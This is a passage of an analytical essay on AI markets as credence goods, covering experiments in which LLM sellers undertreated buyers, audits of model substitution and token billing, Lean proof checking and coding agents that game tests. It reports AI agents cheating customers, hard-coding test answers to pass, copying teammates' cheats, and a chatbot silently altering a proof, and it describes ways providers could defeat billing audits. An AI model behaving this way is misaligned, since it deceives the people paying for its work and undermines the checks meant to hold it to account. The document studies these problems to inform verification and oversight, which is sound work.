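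In the one-round markets without safeguards, buyers stayed away unless the sellers had instructions to maximise the total payoff. With liability, every buyer traded, whatever the sellers' instructions.

Under verifiability, the buyers' choices made little sense given the sellers' margins. Sellers with no stated objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, and attracted every buyer. The cheap treatment is more profitable at those prices, so a buyer should expect to get it whichever treatment they need, for an average gain of 5 minus 4, or 1, which is less than the 1.6 for staying out. Self-interested sellers charged about 5 and 9, which are equal markups, and attracted nobody, although an honest seller at those prices would have left buyers with a gain of 3. Buyers seem to have responded to how high the prices were rather than to the incentives they gave sellers.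 They were still right to avoid the self-interested sellers, who intended to cheat them despite the equal markups.

Erlei saw the same thing happen to human buyers. The seller was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which was told to maximise its payoff and given a record of how 300 human buyers had chosen. Under verifiability it set prices of 4 and 8, which gave equal markups, and attracted 67% of buyers, about the same share as human sellers did. It then gave all of them the cheap treatment, although treating them honestly would have earned it just as much. This violated the assumption behind the equal-markup result, which is that indifferent sellers choose to be honest.

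In GPT-5.1's 16-round markets, prices fell quickly and most buyers were soon trading, but sellers did not become honest. Sellers with no stated objective or a selfish one undertreated between 87% and 100% of buyers with major problems, with or without verifiability and reputation. Among the students, the rate ranged from 36% to 73% in the same four versions of the market. The AI buyers kept coming back as long as prices were low, so sellers had little to lose by cheating. Erlei and Meub did not run these longer markets with liability.

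Erlei and Meub's figures are a poor basis for their conclusion that verifiability often reduced the agents' total income. If half of all buyers have a major problem and sellers undertreat all of those buyers, a group can earn at most 12 per round. Yet the agents with no stated objective earned 14.6 without safeguards or reputation, and 8 with verifiability added. The reported prices and payoffs imply that about 37% of the buyers who traded had a major problem in the first case, and about 60% in the second. If the share had been half in both cases, income would have been slightly higher with verifiability. The same imbalance undermines the finding that reputation raised income for these agents and lowered it for self-interested ones, but it doesn't affect the rates of undertreatment.

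In the longer markets, the sellers' instructions mattered far more than verifiability or reputation. When sellers were told to care about fairness or the total payoff, undertreatment fell to between 0% and 13%. Sellers told to care about fairness evened out earnings by overtreating a quarter or more of the buyers with minor problems, much as some students had done. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff charged so little that, without verifiability, they lost about 1 per round. Since all the sellers in a market had the same instruction, we can't tell from these results whether a considerate seller would survive against selfish rivals.

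### Sellers who disclose their model's objective

Erlei put different kinds of seller in competition. Human sellers could either set prices and treat customers themselves or delegate both jobs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version the model always maximised the seller's payoff, and in another the seller could choose the model's objective. Most sellers delegated, and more did so when they could choose the objective. Of the sellers who chose an objective, a small majority picked one that took the buyer's payoff into account.

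When buyers could not see a model's objective and there were no safeguards, 53% went to a self-interested model, probably because it charged less. When they could see the objective, only 11% did, and the share going to models that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Groups then earned 74% of the maximum possible income, compared with 51% or 52% when the objective was hidden or always selfish. Disclosure thus achieved more than half of what liability did in the same experiment.

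Disclosure worked under favourable conditions, though. The disclosed objective was always true, because the experimenter had written it into the model's instructions. Sellers also chose it without knowing that buyers might see it, so nobody chose a kind objective to attract buyers. Erlei warns that buyers would probably treat such disclosures as cheap talk if no regulation made them credible. Sellers also have a reason to resist disclosure. Without safeguards, they earned the most, 1.9 each, when every model was selfish and buyers couldn't see its objective, compared with 1.5 when sellers chose the objectives and buyers could see them. An AI company that publishes the principles its models should follow has a further problem, because it may fail to train the models to follow them.

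### From the laboratory to AI companies

The software in these experiments enforced liability perfectly by making undertreatment impossible, so no buyer had to notice a bad result, prove who caused it or collect damages. Efficiency of 80% or more is therefore close to the best that liability could achieve, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer expect liability to work less well in practice. Some treatments fail through bad luck, and a car that breaks down again after a few weeks may have a new fault or a careless owner. A company whose AI-written software fails after its own staff have edited it would likewise face the argument that the staff caused the failure.

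The disappointing result for verifiability is more informative because verifiability was also perfect. Buyers had free and certain protection against overcharging, yet many sellers still undertreated them. An AI company that could prove which model produced each answer would give its customers the same protection. It might set its margins more carefully than a student does, but customers who choose mainly on price would give it no reason to make those margins equal across models.

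The share of honest students is weak evidence of the share of honest companies. An honest student gave up one euro of their own money, while a manager deciding whether to pay for a safety programme has far more at stake and answers to investors. The AI agents are no better as stand-ins for firms. GPT-5.1's behaviour as a seller is evidence about what may happen when companies let such agents trade for them, not about how OpenAI treats its customers. The results may not generalise to other agents either. When Erlei had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play both sides, no buyer traded without liability, even when sellers were instructed to be considerate, whereas GPT-5.1's buyers sometimes did.

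Buyers in the experiments also had better information than buyers in many AI markets. Every player learned after each round whether the treatment had worked, and reputation still did little to prevent undertreatment. Users who never find out that an AI's answer was wrong have even less information on which to base a developer's reputation.

Finally, only buyers could be hurt in these experiments, and they had chosen to take the risk. If a developer skimps on safety testing and a criminal uses its model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss, though it may never have bought anything from the developer. The experiments' liability rule required sellers only to solve their own customers' problems, so even perfect enforcement would not help the hospital.

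## Can buyers verify which model and how much computation they paid for?

In the experiments, software prevented sellers from billing for treatments they had not supplied. Customers of AI developers have no such protection. They send a request and receive a text and a charge, but the processing happens on machines the seller controls. To know what they bought, they would have to verify which model answered, how many tokens it used, and how much reasoning the seller allowed it. Outsiders can now test each of these to some extent, but the tests work worst on closed models, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

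Customers pay one rate per token they send and another per token the model writes. The tokens the model writes include its reasoning, much of which the large developers hide. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged for all of the reasoning by its o1 and o3 models but returned only a short summary, that Google also returned summaries for its Gemini 2.5 models, and that Anthropic showed only part of the reasoning. Developers have legitimate reasons for hiding it. The full reasoning would help rivals train similar models and help attackers get round safeguards, and it could expose private information. But hidden reasoning can be many times longer than the answer, so customers may be paying mostly for text that nobody outside the company sees.

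### Which model answered

Buyers can't reliably verify what they paid for by asking the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a hidden instruction to call themselves Meta's Llama, and the models generally did. Models gave reliable answers about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time.

Writing style is a better clue to which model a buyer is getting. In earlier research, classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. But a provider can also save money by quantising a model, or storing its weights at lower precision. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. A swap that no classifier can detect may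 do most buyers little harm, though Cai and colleagues warn that it could subtly affect a model's safety. They also describe how a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the model it advertised.

A provider that swaps models for only some requests is harder to catch, partly because honest providers also change the text when they choose how much randomness to allow, penalise repetition or add their own instructions. *API-TAIL* runs the advertised model over each returned answer and calculates how improbable the words are under that model. Unusual settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts for the shift. Individual answers from a different model still have unusual scores after this adjustment, and the auditor counts them.

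When a tenth of 200 requests were diverted to a substitute model, this audit detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. Two older tests, adjusted to allow for the same range of honest settings, never detected a swap of that size. But the new audit almost always failed to detect one substitute, the previous release of the same model as served by its own developer. Under ordinary user settings, it detected that swap only 7% of the time even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

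The method also needs the weights, so outsiders can use it on open models such as Qwen and Gemma but not on GPT or Claude. With a closed model, an auditor can only compare a suspect service's answers with answers bought from the developer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that works from returned text alone. It can also estimate how much of the traffic went to a weaker model, if the auditor already has that model's fingerprint. Such comparisons can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer, because the developer's own answers are the standard.

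### How many tokens it used

Even when customers can see all the text, they can't be sure how many tokens the model generated, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge for the same word. Competition makes this more tempting, because a provider that halves its price per token and reports twice as many tokens earns as much per answer as an honest rival while looking half as expensive.

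If providers had to publish the probability of each token, odd splits would look suspicious. Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Their simple procedure, which splits a few tokens and then checks the result, overcharged users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2%. The model could choose among nearly all tokens in that test, including unlikely ones. Under tighter settings, the overcharge fell to 1.8% and then 0.28%.

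Velasco and colleagues favor charging by the character instead of by the token, so that providers gain nothing by splitting the same text into more tokens. This doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because customers can't count its characters either.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* proposes an outside auditor with access to the model's probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for that text and subtracts this from the number the provider reported. The auditor then multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1 + *λE*, where *E* is the difference and *λ* is a small weight. If the provider is honest, the score does not tend to rise, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5%. With *λ* at 0.07, the value used for the Llama model, a provider that added three tokens to every answer would raise the score by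 21% each time. Ignoring chance variation, the score would pass 20 at the sixteenth answer. In tests on simulated providers, the audit caught the dishonest providers within about 70 answers and raised no false alarms.

Hoque and colleagues found a way around this audit. Their simulated provider adds 10,000 tokens to the count for every tenth answer and subtracts 41 from the count for each of the others. Because the score is a product, nine small understatements can shrink it more than one huge overstatement raises it. With *λ* at 0.01, for example, each understatement multiplies the score by 0.59 and the overstatement multiplies it by 101, so after ten answers it is at about 87% of its starting value. Over 1,000 answers, the provider billed for 50.85% more tokens than it had used, and the audit did not flag it.

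This attack is less practical than it sounds. The figures imply that an honest answer averaged about 1,900 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English. Many of the inflated bills would have listed more tokens than the answer had characters, and a customer could spot this by counting. If the provider added only 1,000 tokens to every tenth answer, it would gain about 4%.

The attacks on audits of hidden reasoning are more serious because the customer cannot see the tokens to count them. In one such audit, CoIn, the provider commits to a record of the reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens, and an auditor checks whether sampled blocks fit the answer in meaning. A copied block fits as well as the original, so the provider can repeat the same reasoning many times. This inflated the count by 1,469% on average, which would turn a $100 bill into one of $1,569. When the auditor rejected exact copies,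 adding a few stray tokens to each copy still inflated the count by 687%. In another audit, PALACE, the auditor predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer, using a model trained on data from the provider. Hoque and colleagues tampered with that data and raised the predictions by 247%.

They conclude that no audit can guarantee honest billing if its evidence comes from the company being audited. This conclusion fits CoIn and PALACE well. It fits the audit of visible text less well, because there the auditor makes an independent estimate, and the weakness is in how the score combines the errors.

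### How much reasoning the task needed

A customer who gets the right model and an accurate token count can still pay for a longer answer than necessary. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests five ways for a provider to lengthen answers, such as a hidden instruction to explain more. On four open models, each method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. Lengthening answers this way is overtreatment, because the provider does the extra work, whereas billing for invented tokens is overcharging.

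Their audit relies on the fact that an answer already padded this much won't get much longer on request. The auditor asks each of 20 questions twice, once as it stands and once with a request that encourages a longer answer. An honest service's second answer should be much longer. If it is hardly longer, or is shorter, the provider may have padded the first. The audit needs no access to the model and takes only 40 requests. It caught 85.1% of cheats, averaged over every share of requests that a provider might pad, and its false-alarm rate was below 2%.

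None of these audits tests whether a model did too little reasoning. A customer who pays for "extended" thinking isn't told how much to expect, so they have no amount to check against, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that thinking time is not directly comparable across models.

### What real proof would require

Stronger verification would need evidence that the provider can't fabricate. There are three main candidates:

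| Method | How it works | What it could prove | Cost and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A sealed area of the chip runs the model, or only counts tokens, and signs a receipt | That a particular program, and the model if it runs inside, handled the request | Cheaper to run than cryptographic proof, but needs special hardware and trust in its maker |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider computes a mathematical proof along with the answer | That a particular model produced the answer, without revealing its weights | A large amount of extra computation for big models |
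| Re-execution | A third party runs the model itself on a sample of requests | That the answers and token counts fit the advertised model | Cheap for small open models, but the third party needs the weights |

Nobody has firmly estimated what the first two methods would cost for the largest models, and Hoque and colleagues treat their cost at scale as an open problem. For re-execution, the nearest figure comes from *API-TAIL*, whose audit of 200 answers cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. That audit only scores existing text, on models of around 30 billion parameters. Repeating hours of reasoning by a much larger model would cost far more, though an auditor could check a small random sample.

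A sealed counter would solve the "Damascus" problem because it would record the tokens the model actually generated. It wouldn't verify hidden reasoning, since a provider could feed padding through the counter and get a valid receipt. To prevent that, the seal would have to cover the running of the model. To reveal a hidden instruction to ramble, it would have to cover the provider's instructions as well.

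Closed developers would also have to give an outsider access to their systems. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* cites a precedent in the EU's AI Act, which gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have proved insufficient. A developer might offer proof voluntarily if customers paid more for it, but in the main laboratory experiment, verifiability on its own hardly made buyers more willing to trade.

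### Evidence of actual cheating

Most of this research concerns what a dishonest provider could do, and the evidence that anyone has done it comes from resellers. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on answers from official services and then tested ten gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one account. At five of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, at least 89% of the answers looked like GPT-5's, close to the 97% for OpenAI's own service. At the other four, the share ranged from 13% to 71%.

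In a test on GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. But Lin and colleagues calculated the expected charges from the gateways' own token counts. One of the eight reported about 365,000 output tokens for a set of questions on which OpenAI's service reported 201,000. That gateway may have served a wordier model or invented tokens, and comparing its charges with its published prices can't distinguish between the two.

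The unofficial services that Zhang and colleagues studied are even harder to hold to account, because a buyer with good evidence of a swap might have nobody to present it to. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services have since closed.

Chen and colleagues flagged 7 of 15 third-party services for signs of padding, but they stress that this does not prove intent. The signs themselves may also be unreliable. All seven services advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while the four that advertised the older GPT-4o-mini scored zero. Chen and colleagues set their threshold for flagging a service using much smaller open models, so the newer GPT models may have triggered it only because they respond less to a request for length.

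None of these studies found a developer inventing tokens or secretly swapping models on its own service. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the studies of substitution used the developers' own services as the baseline.

### Paying by the token or by the month

If a provider charges 50% above its costs for every token, a treatment that costs 2 sells for 3 and one that costs 6 sells for 9. The provider earns 1 on the first and 3 on the second, so it profits more by giving everyone the expensive one. Earning the same amount on both would need a different price list, such as a fixed fee of 1 per request plus tokens at cost, which gives prices of 3 and 7.

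Verified token counts would help even without equal markups, but only partly. If a seller can invent tokens and isn't liable for bad results, every customer gets the cheap treatment, and the surplus is at most 3 per customer if customers keep buying. With verified counts and prices of 3 and 9, the seller has to do the work it bills for, so it overtreats instead, and the surplus rises to 4. Reaching the full surplus of 6 would require both verified counts and equal markups.

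With a monthly subscription, the seller saves 4 on each request it sends to the cheap model instead of the expensive one. Proof of which model answered would not change this, because the subscriber is not charged a higher price for the expensive model that they could refuse to pay. Such proof is even less useful when the product includes a router. A subscriber who could prove that GPT-5's router had picked a weaker model would only have proved that the product worked as described.

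OpenAI discloses a good deal about its routing. From March 2026, subscribers who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead, and business customers could choose the small model as the default for automatic routing. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked, but users cannot verify the answer.

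The clearest case of a seller changing the service under a fixed fee came in early 2026. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two of ChatGPT's settings, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also reduced Extended, the setting for people who wanted more reasoning, and did not restore it until February 4. For those 25 days, subscribers who chose Extended got less thinking than before under the same label. OpenAI recorded all this in an entry in its notes dated February 4, the day after it made another small cut to Standard.

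Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code that March, which fits the same incentive, but the motive is hard to isolate. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and that lower effort also made subscribers' usage allowances last longer. Its direct service for developers, which bills by the token, was unaffected. The theory would predict this, but a simpler explanation is that all the changes were in the Claude Code software. One of those changes, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, made the work worse and probably also used up subscribers' allowances faster.

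In both cases the company reversed at least part of the change. Anthropic did so after complaints from programmers, who can see when code doesn't work. Subscribers who can't judge the answers have less basis for complaint. A flat fee depends on liability, which would help these subscribers only if they could show that an answer was wrong.

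## Code and formal proofs as tasks whose results can be checked

A programmer who buys code from an AI company can run it, and a mathematician who buys a formal proof can have a computer check every step. Neither needs to know which model did the work or how long it reasoned. A seller can be held liable only where buyers can show that a result is bad. These buyers can show this, so they can refuse to pay for the result or move to another seller. If customers can discipline AI sellers at all, they should be able to do so for code and formal proofs.

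### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof is a proof checked in full, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to software. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular such program among mathematicians. The user writes a theorem's statement and proof in Lean's language, and Lean expands the proof into a long expression that spells out every step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step obeys fixed rules and that the whole expression proves the statement. Mistakes elsewhere in Lean do little harm, since the kernel should reject any faulty expression that results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so the buyer doesn't have to trust the author.

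AI agents can now write in weeks the kind of formal proof that used to take people years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents proved in 11 days that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines, and according to Anthropic, humans wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days and had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems they found in the published record.

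Nobody could read 43 million lines, and checking them doesn't require it, but running the check takes some effort. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports that his own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores. A buyer who needs the seller's computer to check the seller's work still has to trust the seller to some extent.

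The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past an outdated version of an independent checker through a second, unrelated bug. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the fault. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which has a proof of its own consistency. A buyer who runs them all will be misled only if every one of them wrongly accepts the same proof.

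Breitner, who created a verified proof-checking kernel with Claude's help, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has yet to see an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Mathematicians used his kernel to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November.

Buyers also need to check what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean placing blue ticks beside a sham proof a few lines long. The sham proof used an option that depends on Lean's compiler being correct, as well as its kernel, and the compiler had a bug. A one-line command that lists a proof's axioms reveals the trick. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

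### Whether the statement says what the buyer meant

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one the buyer intended. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no one could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the conditions of a theorem contradict each other, for instance, Lean will accept a proof that doesn't address the intended problem.

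For Fermat's Last Theorem, the risk that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem is small. The statement is one line long, and a program called a comparator confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, a library that human experts check. Buyers of the classification of finite simple groups must take more on trust, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including definitions of most of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. When Buzzard wrote his post for Xena, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition picked out the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning would not catch a definition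 so loose that it let in extra groups, but an expert can read 5,600 lines to check for that.

Some buyers may not notice that they got a different theorem from the one they wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 papers, out of 290 with code, in which the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it.

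A buyer who wants to understand why a theorem is true gets even less protection. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot corrected the error without saying so and returned a Lean proof that passed the check, although the written argument was still wrong. They also found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five. The theorem is proved either way, but the written explanation still needs a human referee.

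A checked proof also doesn't rule out overtreatment. About 7% of the substantive lines in Claude's Fermat proof came from failed early efforts. Hales reports that another AI proof, on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. A customer who paid by the token would have paid for the extra lines. The customer would also pay when the model stopped without a proof, and couldn't tell whether the statement was false, too hard, or not worth more of the seller's computing time.

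### What passing tests shows about code

Programmers usually check code with tests. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so passing shows that the code works on the inputs tested, whereas a proof can cover every input. de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct for all inputs. Compression is unusually easy to specify, because decompressing a compressed file should return the original. Most companies could not state so exactly what their billing software should do, so they have to rely on tests.

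Tests miss some plainly wrong code. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives models real problem reports from open-source projects and tests the code changes, or patches, that they propose. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different, equally good solution can fail. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that the team behind a stronger set of tests for SWE-bench had to repair tests in 53 of 500 tasks for this kind of reason. A seller accused of supplying bad code can therefore blame the test, sometimes correctly.

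A correct patch may still be unfit for use. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) notes that it can contain duplicated logic, fragile assumptions or needless complexity. These become problems for the buyer later, when somebody has to change the code.

The best measurement of this gap comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. According to The Decoder, METR had four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 AI-written patches for three well-known Python projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in such decisions. The reasons, as summarised on daily.dev, included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure at the main task. METR doesn't treat the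 result as a limit on what AI can do, because the newest models tested date from 2025 and couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. Still, a buyer who relied only on the tests would have had about even odds of accepting code that an expert would have rejected.

Maintainers also miss problems in the code they accept. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 patches that AI agents had written to make programs faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 that came with tests, 17 had tests that the old, slow code also passed, so those tests could not have shown an improvement. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied, including some in which a security scanner flagged new problems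 that nobody had visibly discussed.

### Models that game the tests

A model can also pass a test by cheating. If a test expects the answer 7 for a certain input, the model can add a line that returns 7 for that input and leave the real problem unsolved. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures this by giving models tests that contradict the task, so a model can pass them all only by cheating. On one version, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time.

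*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used the same benchmark to study whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected value. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed a test, or report the fault. Many agents also saw a record of their teammates' submissions, sometimes with labels showing whether the system had accepted them.

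The figures below come from several of the experiments, all with the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
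| An unlabelled cheat, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, plus the same warning | 82% |

The second row matters most for buyers. No agent had cheated yet, and the instructions still prohibited cheating, but a single sentence about how the system would judge the work made almost half of the agents cheat. Many customers say something similar when they tell a coding agent to keep going until the tests pass.

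Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

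The setting is harsher than most real work, because honest code could never pass every test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed greatly. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents and 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These results don't establish a general ranking of the companies, since in another 2026 study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

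### Paying by result

Under payment by result, a buyer pays nothing if the check shows that the seller failed. In the baseline example, this is only just enough to deter undertreatment, because the competitive flat price is 4 and a seller saves exactly 4 by undertreating. If the check misses any failures, undertreating is more profitable unless the buyer can also impose a penalty. A proof checker comes close to the perfect check that this arrangement requires, but a set of visible tests falls well short.

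Checking the work also takes the buyer time and effort. Anthropic recounts that a prize of 100,000 gold marks, offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. The entrants risked only their own time, but someone had to find the mistake in each attempt. If the organisers could have required proofs in Lean, a computer would have rejected the incorrect ones.

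Some AI companies already charge by result. In 2023 Intercom introduced Fin, a customer-service agent, at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. It therefore charges the same whether the customer was satisfied or gave up. Intercom's clients can look for repeat complaints to tell these cases apart, but a seller paid this way gains nothing by doing so on their behalf.

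Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains what such payment does to the work that nobody measures. A buyer hires an agent who divides effort between tasks, and the buyer can measure only some of them. Take two tasks, with only the first measurable, and an agent who doesn't mind risk. The best reward for each extra unit of measured effort is then

*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

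where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what an extra unit of each kind of effort is worth to the buyer, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour spent on passing tests is worth 10 to the buyer, and an extra hour spent on making the code easy to maintain is worth 12. If each hour on tests displaces half an hour of the other work, the best reward is 10 − 6, or 4. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −2, so any reward for passing tests does harm.

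Holmström and Milgrom use the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics expected to draw effort away from teaching creative thinking. In an extreme case, where the buyer needs both measured and unmeasured work and the agent finds them equally tiring, Holmström and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is better than any reward for the measured task. An agent on a fixed wage earns the same from either kind of work, so has no reason to neglect one, just as a garage with equal markups has no reason to prefer one repair over another.

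The fixed wage works only if the agent would make some effort without a reward, out of pride or habit. A buyer who switches to a flat monthly fee to prevent gaming may therefore get undertreatment instead. Better measurement is the way out of this dilemma, and programmers can get it by keeping some tests hidden from the model. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests.

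### Do buyers punish the failures they can see?

The clearest case of a developer responding to complaints about test-gaming is from 2025. Programmers complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, sometimes wrote code to satisfy the tests instead of solving the problem. Anthropic had described the same behavior in the document it published with the model. When it launched Claude 4 in May, it said the new models were 65% less likely to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that invited them. Anthropic chose those tasks and measured the results itself, and it might have fixed the problem without any complaints, since a model that fakes results is also less useful to Anthropic's own engineers. But companies advertise what they think customers want, so the announcement suggests that Anthropic expected the improvement to help sales.

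There is little sign that Anthropic lost many customers because Claude 3.7 cheated. Claude was winning business customers throughout 2025, largely because it was good at coding. Programmers seem to have treated the cheating as an annoyance in a product they otherwise preferred, which is sensible if they could catch most of the cheats themselves. Competition then rewards the model with the best overall results, and a developer can make up for some cheating by making the model more capable. This fits Vaid's results, in which every OpenAI model studied still cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat, a year and a half after the complaints about Claude 3.7.

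Buyers also have to check the work before they can punish a seller for doing it badly, and many barely check. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 57% of performance patches by AI agents and 65% of those by humans, so they seem somewhat more wary of AI. But the median time to acceptance was about two minutes for accepted AI patches, compared with more than two and a half hours for human ones. Two minutes is hardly long enough to find out whether a program has become faster, though some programmers may have reviewed the agent's work before formally proposing it.

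When maintainers reject AI-written code, the seller of the model may never hear of it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) studied proposed changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Some maintainers named a concrete fault, such as an incorrect fix or code that wouldn't build, but most closed the proposal without comment. The rejection hurts the submitter's reputation, while the company that sold the model has already been paid and doesn't learn what went wrong. Feedback is more direct when paying customers complain to the seller about a product they use every day, as they did before Anthropic reversed the lower default effort in Claude Code.

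### What carries over to work that nobody can check

Skill at coding probably carries over to other tasks, so a model that has learned to work through a long program should also be better at working through a long contract. If skill does carry over, *d* is negative in Holmström and Milgrom's formula, because effort on the measured task makes the other task easier. Buyers of both kinds of work then gain when developers compete over code.

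Care is more likely to suffer. A developer that wants its model to look for a clause whose absence the customer would never notice must pay experts to judge the answers and pay for the computation to produce them. The same money could raise the model's score on a coding benchmark that customers compare. Here *d* is positive, and the more buyers reward results on code, the less the developer has to spend on quality they can't see. The same is true of much safety work.

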